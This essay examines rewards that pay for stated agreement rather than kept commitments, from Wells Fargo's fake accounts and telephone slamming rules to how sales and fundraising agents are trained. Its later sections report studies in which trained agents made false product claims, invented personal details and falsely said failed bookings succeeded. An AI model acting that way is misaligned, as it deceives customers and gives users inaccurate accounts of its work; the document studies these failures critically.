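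The timing pattern seen at the software company also appears in manufacturing, where firms sell more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the beginning than they do in the middle, beyond the usual seasonal variation. An agent's vendor would have a similar incentive if a client paid $1 for each of the first 1,000 bookings in a month and $2 for each one after that.

Supervisors may not correct the problem, since they can have quotas too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers close to a quota. He estimated that wanting to reach that quota explained 13–15% of the managers' decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

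### Wells Fargo and the accounts nobody asked for

At Wells Fargo, the bank Holmström used as an example, sales targets eventually led to sales without customers' consent. Branch staff had goals for how many products they sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards. According to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors, a banker in early 2012 could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for about 11, and $800 for 13.

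Employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than they blamed the bonuses. The bank ranked districts against each other in daily reports, and some managers phoned their staff several times a day to ask about sales. Leaders of the branch network set goals that they expected only half the regions to meet.

Some of what followed resembles the behavior predicted for an agent rewarded for each yes. In Arizona, managers encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts, sometimes several on one day, which is a way to get sales credit repeatedly from the same person. Bankers also held back December accounts so that they would count towards the new targets in an annual January sales drive.

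The bank did track a measure closer to the outcome, the *funding rate*, which is the share of new accounts into which the customer put more than a trivial sum. It is somewhat like a keep rate. The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 as the goals became harder to meet. From 2008 onward, it was lower in January than in the average month.

Senior leaders tolerated this because they feared that tighter standards would also reduce sales of products that customers did use. The argument has some merit, because an agent with a lower keep rate can still produce more kept commitments in total. The head of the Arizona branches argued similarly when she told a manager to stay above the bank's 87.5% guideline but to consider the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. But the senior leaders didn't adequately consider that some customers might not have funded their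 accounts because they had never agreed to open them.

Because incentives depended partly on new accounts receiving money, some bankers also faked the funding. They opened an account without the customer's knowledge and briefly moved money into it from the customer's existing account. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2016) reports the bank's own analysis, which found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that might have been opened and funded this way between May 2011 and July 2015. About 85,000 of these possible cases had led to fees, totaling about $2 million. Employees had also submitted 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. The CFPB itself found that employees had opened hundreds of thousands of unauthorized deposit accounts.

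Wells Fargo accepted that order without admitting most of the findings, but it admitted much more in a later $3 billion settlement, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes. Staff had forged signatures and changed customers' contact details to keep customers from learning about the accounts or receiving the bank's satisfaction surveys. Employees had corrupted the count of accounts, the check on whether customers used them, and the survey that might have revealed the problem. An agent that can write to a clinic's calendar could similarly create bookings that no patient requested if its reward depended only on the calendar.

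The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees and announced in 2016 that it would end product sales goals in its branches. The funding rate had been recovering since 2013, when newspaper coverage drew attention to the problem, and had passed 95% by 2016. Faked funding probably doesn't explain the recovery, because the number of suspect accounts fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015.

The CFPB's order also required an independent review of how the bank obtained consent. Among other things, the reviewer had to consider whether the bank gave customers a grace period before charging fees and closed accounts with no "customer-initiated activity" during that period. Money moved by a banker wouldn't count as customer-initiated activity.

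### Time to change one's mind

Laws on *cooling-off periods* apply a similar idea to sales in general by letting buyers withdraw after agreeing. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires door-to-door sellers to tell customers that they can cancel within three business days for a full refund. The rule covers purchases of $25 or more at the buyer's home. For sales at temporary locations away from the seller's usual premises, such as a rented hall, the threshold has been $130 since 2015.

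In the United States, the FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* does little about AI sellers because it doesn't cover sales made entirely by phone or online, where most conversational agents work. The rule applies when the seller or a representative "personally solicits the sale", and it's unclear whether software can do that. It would probably still apply if a human salesperson brought an agent to the door on a tablet.

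European law goes further, allowing consumers in the EU and the UK to withdraw from most purchases made at a distance within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. Exceptions include custom-made goods and hotel bookings for particular dates. The rules define a distance sale as one made without a face-to-face meeting, so a purchase by phone or chat qualifies whether the consumer deals with a human or an AI agent. A 2023 EU directive also requires businesses that sell through websites and apps to provide an online withdrawal function from June 2026.

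A cooling-off period matters most when agreeing triggers a payment, since someone who has only promised to donate can simply not donate. Under the earlier invented policy that charged people's cards during the call, 40 of the 58 payers wanted their money back. If the agent earned credit only for sales that outlasted the cooling-off period, this policy would score 18 if all 40 cancelled and 48 if only 10 did. The policy that informs people and asks once would score 29, assuming none of its payers cancelled. The right to cancel therefore removes the first policy's advantage only if nearly three-quarters of the people who regret paying use it.

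The US rule doesn't require sellers to report cancellations, so there's no official count of how many buyers cancel. The low-ball experiment gives some reason to doubt that people freely use a right to cancel, since most of the students who had agreed went ahead even after hearing the early start time. A low cancellation rate could mean that customers are content, feel bound by what they said, or forgot.

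### Having someone else confirm the yes

American telephone law instead requires companies to verify a customer's agreement before it takes effect. From the 1980s, some long-distance companies switched customers to their own service without permission, a practice known as *slamming*. The Federal Communications Commission's *Verification of orders for telecommunications service* (2021) bars a company from submitting a switch until it has confirmed the customer's authorization, for instance with a signature or through an independent third party.

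In the third-party method, the salesperson connects the customer to a verifier and then has to leave the call. The verifier asks whether the person has authority to make the change, wants to make it, and understands that it is a change of company and not an upgrade. The conversation has to be in the same language as the sales call, and the company must keep a recording for two years. The verifier can't belong to the phone company or have any financial incentive to confirm the switch. A developer could copy this arrangement by having a separate system, one not rewarded for getting a yes, question the customer after the sales agent has left.

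Some sellers found ways around verification. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers From Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2017) describes agents who recorded people saying "yes" by pretending to call about a package delivery. Others misled customers during the sales call, so that the customers sincerely told the verifier they agreed to something they had misunderstood.

The FCC's 2018 order of the same name dealt with this by invalidating the authorization if the sales call contained a material misrepresentation, even if the recording seemed to be in order. Leaving out an important fact can count as misrepresentation, and the FCC declined to require proof that the seller intended to mislead. That makes the rule easier to apply to software, because nobody has to decide whether an agent meant to deceive. Once a customer makes a credible complaint, the company has to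 produce evidence to rebut it.

The FCC handled 8,761 slamming complaints in 1995 and 20,475 in 1997. By July 2025, when it proposed simplifying the verification rules, it had received no complaints that year that described a slam. This drop doesn't show that verification solved the problem, because by then few households had the kind of phone service that the rules cover. Three-quarters of American adults had only a cell phone in 2023, and mobile and internet phone services are exempt. In recent years, most people who complained of slamming had been moved to an exempt service.

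The 2025 proposal would let each company design its own reasonable procedure, but if a customer disputed a switch, the company would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it had followed that procedure. The detailed rules still appeared in a January filing, the FCC's *Implementation of the Subscriber Carrier Selection Changes Provisions of the Telecommunications Act* (2026). Those rules bind the phone company no matter who makes the call, so they should cover an AI seller working on its behalf. They also permit automated verification, as long as the customer can ask for a live person at any time.

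### Taking back the commission

Employers can also check salespeople by clawing back commission if the customer cancels. Insurers often do this when a policyholder stops paying in the first few years. Telephone law takes back more than the gain from slamming, which is switching a customer's provider without permission. The offending company owes the customer's chosen provider 150% of what the customer paid it, and the FCC requires that provider to refund or credit the customer 50% of that payment.

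Clawbacks can also change how people work, even when the sums are the same. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a field experiment at 294 car dealerships. Some received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets, while others received the same bonuses afterwards. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, a revenue loss of $45 million over four months. The researchers attribute this kind of harm to stronger incentives for gaming. The result suggests that a business shouldn't assume the two payment schedules will affect human staff in the same way. It doesn't show that reclaiming commission on cancelled sales would backfire, because the dealerships had to return bonuses for missing sales targets, not for cancellations.

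Wells Fargo took back the most money from the executives responsible for its sales system. Wells Fargo (2017) announced it was taking back a further $28 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. With earlier measures, the total came to more than $180 million. By then, many of the accounts were over five years old. Because nobody had expected the penalty, it could have done little to discourage the people who set the sales goals.

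## What dialogue agents are rewarded for in research and commerce

Many developers of dialogue agents reward the agent when a user agrees to something. Others reward it for sounding like an expert salesperson, and one vendor charges its clients when a customer stops replying.

### The Save the Children conversations

The 1,017 chats that Wang and colleagues collected have become a popular testing ground for persuasive agents. In the annotated chats, nearly half of the people who agreed to donate then gave less than they had said, or nothing. (The paper's percentages for this group don't fit its total of 236, possibly because the researchers dropped repeat participants, as they did in some of their other analyses.)

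The setup probably made it easier to agree to donate than to give. Each pair was encouraged to keep talking until they reached an agreement. Persuaders received tips and sample sentences, while the other participants knew only that they would be discussing a charity. Participants later entered their donation amounts privately, so they could change their minds without telling anybody. In the 300 annotated chats, 79% of people agreed to donate. Across the whole collection, 54% gave something.

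A developer who trains an agent on these chats can reward either the promise or the private entry, since the data include both.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether any of ten persuasion strategies were linked to donating. Only explaining how the donation worked, for instance that it would come out of the task payment, had a significant positive link. This may be because people who already wanted to give asked about it. But an agent rewarded for a quick yes has an incentive to skip such practical details.

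Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) later studied the whole collection in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, using three language models to label all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns from a list of 41 strategies. Broad categories of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in who donated. Two individual strategies stood out. When persuaders tried to make people feel guilty, 33% donated, compared with 56% in the other chats. When they offered something in return, such as matching the donation, 72% donated, compared with 52% when they didn't.

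These are correlations, and persuaders may have turned to guilt because they were already failing. The timing fits that explanation. People donated in 46% of the chats where guilt appeared early, but in only 16% of those where it first appeared late.

Petrova and colleagues found no significant link between foot-in-the-door and donating. Their main model labeled only 45 turns as foot-in-the-door, which is too few to rule out an effect. Human annotators had found 134 sentences of it in less than a third of the chats, apparently because they used a looser definition. One of their examples, "even a small help is a lot", makes a single request sound easy but doesn't set up a second one. So neither set of labels is a good test of the tactic.

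The turns labeled foot-in-the-door did get some of the warmest replies, averaging 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.37 overall. An agent rewarded for warm replies might therefore learn to use it, whether or not it raised any money. Warmth wasn't meaningless, since people who sounded more positive were more likely to donate, but it said very little about how much they gave. (The amounts themselves need caution. Petrova and colleagues report an average donation of $2.17, while the original paper reports $0.35. Both count 545 donors, so the donation rates are safer to use.)

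### Rewarding the amount someone agrees to give

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a fundraising agent on the Save the Children chats without having it talk to new people during training. The method rewrites old conversations in three steps.

1. A language model acting as a coach reads a finished chat, picks out three places where the persuader could have done better, and writes a replacement for each.
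2. A second model, trained on some of the real chats, continues the conversation from one of those replacements and plays both sides.
3. A third model reads the new conversation and labels it with the amount the donor decided to give, usually between $0 and $2.

The agent then learns from the old and new conversations together, with the label as its reward. Despite the method's name, the coach sees only the chat, including how the donor replied, and not whether anyone paid. The method therefore doesn't use hindsight feedback in the sense of a rating given after the result is known.

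One published example shows how a promise becomes a reward. The coach suggests telling the donor that many people start with just $1. In the rewritten conversation, the simulated donor likes the idea and says they will donate after finishing the task, and the labeling model records a donation of $1.00. A real participant would still have had to enter an amount in the private box, and many who had agreed to donate entered zero.

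If Hong and colleagues had multiplied the value of every simulated promise by the 53% keep rate from the human chats, the same replies would still have scored best. To change the ranking, they would need to know which replies lead to promises that people keep, and the simulated conversations don't contain that information.

The coach also recommended building "a sense of urgency". Its only instructions were to act as an expert in charity persuasion, and nobody had trained it to get commitments, but it suggested a small first request and time pressure, as a sales trainer might.

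The test with real people came closer to measuring donations. Fifteen participants talked to the agents and could keep whatever part of $2 they didn't give, so agreeing to donate cost them money. The trained agent raised an average of $0.57 per conversation, compared with $0.52 for the next best agent. With so few participants, that 5-cent lead could easily be due to chance. The same two agents raised $0.85 and $0.64 from simulated donors, a lead about four times as large.

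Half of the simulated donors had unfriendly or skeptical personalities, and Hong and colleagues attribute the larger lead to this because their agent is best at handling reluctance. That may be right, but the agent may also have learned what works on language models, since GPT-3.5 both labeled the training conversations and played the donors in the test.

In one conversation that Hong and colleagues present as a success, a person says they have their own children to worry about, and the agent replies, "I have children of my own". The agent could have picked up the line from human persuaders, some of whom presumably did have children, but its reward counted dollars and did not penalize lying.

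### A phone agent that asks for a WeChat contact

*IB-RL*, by researchers at ByteDance and the car company Dcar, describes an agent that phones people who have looked at a car online. The agent tries to get their permission to add them on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and the researchers call this the standard target in the industry. A salesperson can then send inspection reports and prices and suggest other cars. The added contact is much like Rackham's "advance", a concrete step that may or may not lead to a sale, and nobody in the study buys a car.

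The agent first learned to imitate about 50,000 transcripts of real calls. It then practiced by reinforcement learning on simulated customers, with a reward of the form

$$R = 0.2\,T + 0.8\,E,$$

where $T$ is a score for the individual turns, with later turns counting for less, and $E$ is a score for how the call ended. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model, did the grading. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a considerate call that fails earns at most 0.2, while an obnoxious one that succeeds earns at least 0.8.

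In the car calls, the researchers trained the simulated customer alongside the seller and rewarded the customer for behaving realistically. They worried that an agent trained against one fixed partner would learn that partner's quirks, and they demonstrated the problem in a bargaining game. One agent reached a deal 89.7% of the time with the model it had trained against, but only 59.6% of the time with DeepSeek, which it had not trained against.

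The seller performed much better when it and the simulated customer had separate rewards. In a variant where they shared one reward, the customer also gained when the seller did well, so the two settled into patterns that raised their joint score without improving the seller. With new customers, that seller got at least one contact in three calls only 38.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the full method.

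#### Agreeing and then doing it

For the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers. Its instructions included the rule "Verbal agreement is not completion". A call counted as a success only if the agent provided a working way to add the contact and the customer then confirmed adding it. The customers used in training could also agree and then ignore or reject the request when it arrived. Simulated customers could therefore break a promise, but only within the few minutes of the call.

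The rule addresses weak agreement a scorer might otherwise accept, such as "sure, add me" from someone trying to hang up. Human reviewers mostly agreed that the recorded successes reflected real consent. But adding a contact takes a few seconds, and a person can delete it just as quickly after the call.

Each agent called every customer three times. The table's success column shows the share of customers who added the contact in at least one call, the researchers' main measure. The per-call average comes from combining that share with their figures for two and three successes.

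| Agent | Success in at least one of three calls | Average success per call | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, imitation only | 62.8% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 9B, full training | 89.6% | 59% | 8.5% |
| 4B, imitation only | 4.8% | 2% | 10.3% |
| 4B, full training | 53.4% | 23% | 28.6% |
| GLM-5.2, instructions only | 85.4% | 54% | 3.8% |

(9B and 4B are the sizes of the models, in billions of parameters. GLM-5.2 is a much more capable general model that had no training for this task.)

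Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the larger agent's success per call and more than tripled its rate of false claims. The smaller agent improved far more from a very low start, but ended with a false-claim rate of 28.6%. These figures probably miss many misleading statements, because the audit flags a statement only when it directly contradicts the car's file, for example by giving the wrong mileage. The audit instructions explicitly allow sales exaggeration and invented facts on subjects the file doesn't cover.

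The evidence is mixed on whether rewarding contacts teaches an agent to lie. All four 9B agents trained by reinforcement learning made more false claims than the one that only imitated real calls. Among the 4B agents, however, one version trained against a fixed customer made slightly fewer, at 9.7%. GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best agent's success with less than half its false claims, so high success doesn't require dishonesty. The reward may just have done too little to discourage false claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro may not have graded them strictly, since its own false-claim rate was 26.8% when it played the salesperson.

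The test simulator penalized other kinds of pressure besides long pitches to busy customers. If the agent kept asking for the contact after a clear refusal, the customer's willingness, trust and patience each dropped by at least 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1. Made-up urgency lowered trust by 0.15 but did not change willingness or patience. The researchers chose these numbers, so real customers may not react in the same proportions.

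Of the 500 customers, 133 were "accidental" leads, which the training instructions describe as people who never meant to register interest and have almost no intention of buying. The best agent got the contact at least once from 448 customers. Even if that included all 367 of the others, at least 81 of the accidental leads, or 61%, must have added the contact too. Some real customers like these might discover that they do want a car, but if most don't, the dealer gets many contacts that never lead to a sale. To find that out, it would have to track whether these customers go on to buy.

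### Copying experts

An agent can also learn to sell without any reward for what the customer does. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Salesman*, trained a telemarketing agent to promote advertising deals to businesses. At each turn, the agent wrote some reasoning and then a reply, and the researchers rewarded it for how closely both resembled what an expert salesperson said at that point in a reference conversation.

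The main part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{bayes}}=\log P(\text{reasoning})+\log P(\text{expert's reply}\mid\text{reasoning}).$$

The first term is higher when the reasoning reads naturally to the model, and the second when the reasoning makes the expert's actual reply more likely. Smaller parts of the reward cover the reply's format, length and similarity in meaning to the expert's. The agent gets no extra reward if the customer says yes in the next turn.

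An agent rewarded for matching experts' replies has no direct incentive to press for a commitment, but it can pick up the habit from the people it copies. Zhang and colleagues also gave their agent a library of call scripts built from past conversations with high conversion rates. If the salespeople in those conversations succeeded partly by hurrying customers, the library will contain scripts that do the same. The agent also can't learn that an expert's line works badly, because its reward counts the expert's reply as correct.

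Thirty sales professionals played the clients in a blind comparison and, judging persuasiveness and professionalism, preferred the trained agent to the untrained model 88.5% of the time. GPT-4, scoring the conversations separately, also rated the trained agent higher overall. The agent's lowest score for factual correctness was 4.65 out of 10, for handling objections. A model that had only imitated the experts' replies scored 4.64, so the reward seems not to have improved accuracy there. Inaccuracy is a problem at that point because a customer who raises an objection is usually asking for the fact that would decide the matter.

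### Scoring interest in a simulated customer

Developers also use tests to choose between models, and a test that counts agreement can favor pushy agents even if nobody trains on it. The main business measure in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* is the "conversion rate", which a language model determines by reading conversations between the agent and a simulated customer, so nobody actually pays for anything. The researchers also score compliance with regulations separately, so an agent that breaks the rules at least scores lower on that measure.

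*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public benchmark for sales agents, with 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English. Half of the score is the customer's buying intent at the end of the conversation, which a classifier rates at one of five levels.

| Level | Points |
|---|---|
| Clear purchase intent | 10 |
| Potential interest | 8 |
| No intention | 6 |
| Perfunctory | 4 |
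| Insulting | 2 |

The agent earns 6 points out of 10 for a customer who plainly has no intention of buying, and fewer for one who gives perfunctory replies. The scale therefore rewards keeping people engaged as well as getting them to buy.

The other half of the score covers selling skill, which a language model judges in four parts. One is "verbal purchase commitment", the customer's own expression of willingness to buy. Another requires a specific next step that both sides acknowledge, so "I'll think about it" gets no credit. The remaining two cover finding out what the customer needs and resolving objections. The judge gives credit only for what appears in the customer's own turns. This prevents one of the easier ways to cheat, in which the agent simply announces that the customer has agreed.

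The benchmark's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.86, but the raters read the same simulated conversations, so their agreement can't show that a high score predicts sales. Similarly, the classifier was trained on 19,178 real marketing conversations that human experts had labeled by how interested the customer sounded, not by whether the customer later paid.

Su and colleagues also gave each simulated customer a number for how inclined it was to buy. The average was 0.33 among customers who closed a deal and 0.31 among those who didn't. Su and colleagues take this as reassurance that the benchmark's results don't simply reflect its settings. But it also means that a simulated customer's yes was almost no evidence that the customer had wanted the product to begin with. The agent might have changed customers' minds with good arguments, but language models are also known to give in to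 weak ones.

A more basic problem was that GPT-4o, when playing the customer, slipped into the salesperson's role in 17.4% of cases, much like the simulated donor in Zeng and colleagues' sample dialogue. Su and colleagues trained their own customer model, which reduced the rate to 8.8%.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* uses a stricter standard. It treats payment as the outcome and sorts the customer's remarks into stages before it, such as considering, deciding and resisting. A customer who sounds decided has reached a late stage, but there is no sale until they pay.

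### Charging when the customer goes quiet

Commercial customer-service agents rarely ask for a promise, but their vendors still have to choose between charging for an early sign of a result and charging for the result itself. In Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, explains why the company decided against charging per user or by usage. "The value comes from the outcome, not the activity," she says. Her argument is reasonable, since a client who pays for activity pays as much for useless answers as for good ones.

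But Intercom can't see whether a customer's problem has gone away. It counts an "assumed resolution" when a customer gets an answer and then, in Sher's words, "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Customers can also confirm a resolution with a reply like "Ok thanks". Intercom applies the same definition when it sells Fin to companies that use other help-desk software.

Counting silence as success has some merit, because most people who get a good answer don't come back to report it, and a vendor that needed explicit confirmation would have a reason to pester customers for it. Intercom also doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied, because Fin hadn't answered anything.

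Intercom's treatment of some other silences is harder to defend. Some clients have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to a human. If a customer asks for more help or for a person, then stops replying without providing that information, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved, provided Fin had already given an answer. Yet Sher also writes that Intercom doesn't charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point. These rules are hard to reconcile, and a client would do well to ask which one applies.

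Intercom gives a refund when a customer returns to the same conversation, no matter how much later, which makes it a better clawback than Zocdoc's. But a customer who phones the company instead, or gives up and cancels, doesn't trigger the refund.

The definition has the side effect of protecting online shoppers from sales pressure by Fin. If a shopper asks for running shoes under $100 and Fin suggests some, Intercom charges the shop $0.99 as long as the shopper doesn't express dissatisfaction. Intercom earns the same whether or not the shopper buys the shoes, so it has no immediate reason to push for the sale.

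#### Booked calls and other "outcomes"

When Fin works as a sales agent, the fee can depend on a commitment. The client owes $9.99 for a qualified prospect when Fin sends them to the next step, such as booking a call with the client's sales team, whether or not they turn up. Zocdoc's charge per booking is the same kind of fee, but a fifth as large.

If Fin decides that a prospect doesn't meet the criteria, Intercom charges $0.99 for a "disqualification". Intercom therefore earns ten times as much from a doubtful prospect if Fin lets them through. The client writes the criteria and can limit this problem by making them strict. A criterion such as "has a budget of at least $5,000" leaves Fin less discretion than "is interested in the product", although Fin may still have only the prospect's word for it.

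Intercom has also broadened what it charges for. It says in a post about the change that an outcome counts when Fin "successfully completes an action it was configured to perform". This can include handing the customer to a human, if the client has set up a procedure that ends that way. The client may want this handoff, and it is easy to verify. But it is an action by Fin that may bring the customer no closer to a solution, so it looks more like activity than outcome under O'Reilly's distinction.

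*What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, a guide from the competing vendor My AskAI, lists HubSpot and Gorgias among other vendors that have billed per resolution. It also cites Stripe's test that a buyer should be able to check the count without taking the vendor's word for it, and says this is where outcome pricing usually runs into trouble. Intercom lets clients open every conversation it has billed them for, but when a customer leaves without replying, the transcript looks the same whether or not the answer helped.

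### Measuring the sale itself

Some developers do measure what customers spend. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes randomized tests of a sales agent on live shopping sites. The main measure is revenue per visitor with the agent minus revenue per visitor in a random group without it, so purchases that people would have made anyway don't count in the agent's favor. Getting more customers to say yes would not improve the result unless it brought in extra money. A sale that the customer later regretted would still count in full, unless the site subtracted refunds.

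The table shows where these systems, and two from earlier sections, fall on the chain from interest to benefit. Two of the events fall outside that chain because they involve no commitment from the customer.

| Link | System | What counts | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customer decision | Zhang and colleagues' telemarketing agent | Closeness to an expert's reasoning and reply | Training |
| No further request for help | Fin, customer service | The customer confirms the answer or leaves | Billing |
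| Interest | Su and colleagues' benchmark | Buying intent in the conversation, plus selling skill | Testing |
| Verbal agreement | Hong and colleagues' fundraising agent | The amount a donor agrees to give | Training and testing |
| Verbal agreement | Zeng and colleagues' fundraising agent | Agreement and amount, minus a penalty for backing out | Training |
| Verbal agreement, as judged by a model | *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* | Conversions in simulated conversations | Testing |
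| Recorded confirmation | *IB-RL* | The customer confirms adding the WeChat contact | Testing |
| Recorded confirmation | Fin, sales | A qualified prospect books a call or takes another set step | Billing |
| Recorded confirmation | Zocdoc's Zo | A booked appointment | Billing |
| Action | *Selling in the Wild* | Extra revenue per visitor | Testing |
| Lasting benefit | None of these | | |

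## Training experiments in which the reward comes before the outcome

Few published experiments train an agent by rewarding stated commitments. Most reward it for approval at the end of a conversation, or for a choice that a simulated customer makes. Like a reward for a stated commitment, these rewards give the agent credit before anyone learns how things turned out. No published experiment appears to compare an agent rewarded for stated commitments with an otherwise identical one rewarded for kept commitments. The closest comparison involves a shopping assistant that customers rated either before or after finding out what they had bought.

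The field's terms can obscure this gap. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) compares its agent with an "outcome-only" agent, but the outcome is a simulated listener's acceptance. The paper's method rewards the agent even earlier, based on the simulated listener's state of mind during the conversation, which raised the rate of full acceptance by 16.7 percentage points.

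### Rating the shop before or after the purchase

The usual way to train an AI system on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare its replies. They usually do this straight after a conversation, so they have to guess how well the advice will work out, and the agent can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare the value a customer foresees with the value that hindsight would show:

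$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world when the conversation ends, such as which features a television has, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind. $EU$ is the benefit the customer can expect from then on. Foresight takes the facts from the customer's beliefs, $b(z)$, which the agent helped to form. Hindsight takes them from a *world model*, $W$, a program that predicts what will happen without relying on what the agent told the customer.

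Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the agent claims that one set has 8K and the customer is 95% sure this is true, buying it has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and a hindsight value of −1. If the agent tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore earns the agent a higher reward than the truth only when the reward is based on foresight value.

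In the main experiment, a language model played a customer who needed a product with a particular feature and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. Each shop offered three products. Its agent could see the listed features of all three, while the customer could see at most their prices. After talking to the agents of two shops, the simulated customer said which had given better service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement before making this judgment.

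Liang and colleagues scored what customers ended up with separately from how satisfied they were. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $950 when a suitable product was available for $770 scored 0.81.

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. An agent built on Llama 2, a small language model from Meta, ended with a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of its customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, and on average its customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, utility and satisfaction both rose, and average utility reached 0.18. Liang and colleagues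 found the same pattern when agents recommended restaurants and online courses.

### How good the simulated hindsight has to be

Waiting for real results is slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. They argue that the simulation can help even if it is inaccurate, because its predictions don't depend on what the agent says, so the agent can't gain by distorting them.

Replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the same 7-billion-parameter model being trained as the agent gave a utility of 0.12 instead of 0.18. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and 0.12 is still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. A weak world model was therefore good enough for this task.

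The result is hard to extend to promises, though. An agent's claims don't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but how the agent gets a patient to agree to an appointment may affect whether they attend. A simulator that didn't use the conversation would give similar patients the same chance of attending however the agent had treated them, so it couldn't penalize pressure that lowers attendance. Basing predictions on the conversation could also cause errors, for example if the simulator predicted attendance whenever the patient sounded enthusiastic. Liang and colleagues' formula lets the customer's state of mind, $z$, affect later behavior, but their simulated customers bought on the spot, so the experiment didn't require predicting whether anyone would follow through.

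Hindsight also has to cover enough of what follows. Liang and colleagues prove that looking only $N$ steps ahead can distort the comparison between two agents by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results in one step. If each step is a week and each week counts for 10% less than the one before, a four-week window could miss up to 59% of the possible difference between the agents. A 26-week window could miss up to 6%. A month of hindsight might therefore show that someone had joined a gym but not that they had stopped going.

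Even accurate hindsight can leave out the products a customer didn't buy. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. An agent trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. During training, the simulated customer had learned whether its purchase was suitable but nothing about the other products, so its feedback couldn't show that the agent had wrongly ruled out a cheaper one. A company that checks only whether customers keep what they buy would also miss this error.

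*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people struggle to judge options before experiencing their effects, which is a reason to ask real users again later. Asking later would avoid the need for a world model, but developers would have to wait for the answers.

### When shoppers learned what they had bought

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of agent with 200 people recruited online. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked an agent about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

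| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The agents' first ratings were nearly the same, but their regret rates differed widely. Many purchases from the agent trained on immediate feedback fit the definition of a premature commitment, because the buyers lacked a fact they wanted and reversed their decision when they learned it.

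Early ratings correlated with utility among people who had used the hindsight-trained agent, but not significantly among those who had used the agent trained on immediate feedback. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, though Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the two correlations differed.

The study is limited as evidence about shopping. Participants were assigned a requirement and spent no money of their own, and the study covered only ten scenarios. The agents generated their answers in advance, so they couldn't adapt to the participants.

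*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the agents trained on immediate feedback more closely, varying the information an agent had about the cheapest product and checking what it claimed. Before training, an agent built on Llama 3 said the product had the desired feature in 11.8% of cases where it didn't, and in 20.9% of cases where the listing gave no information. After training, those figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. Multiple-choice questions about the feature showed that the model still represented the truth fairly accurately but no longer reported it reliably.

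The agent hid drawbacks by making false claims, even though it earned nothing extra for a sale. Of the habits that theory predicts, this one appeared most clearly in these experiments. The experiments couldn't show whether an agent would ask for a commitment too early or too often, because the customer chose what to ask and when to decide.

### Reporting a booking that never happened

In earlier experiments, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained agents on an even simpler reward, the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They repeatedly collected conversations, sorted them by the user's reaction, and retrained the agent to produce more of the kind that users liked.

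In one task, a user asked the agent to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say the booking had gone through, suggest the trip might not be a good idea, or keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

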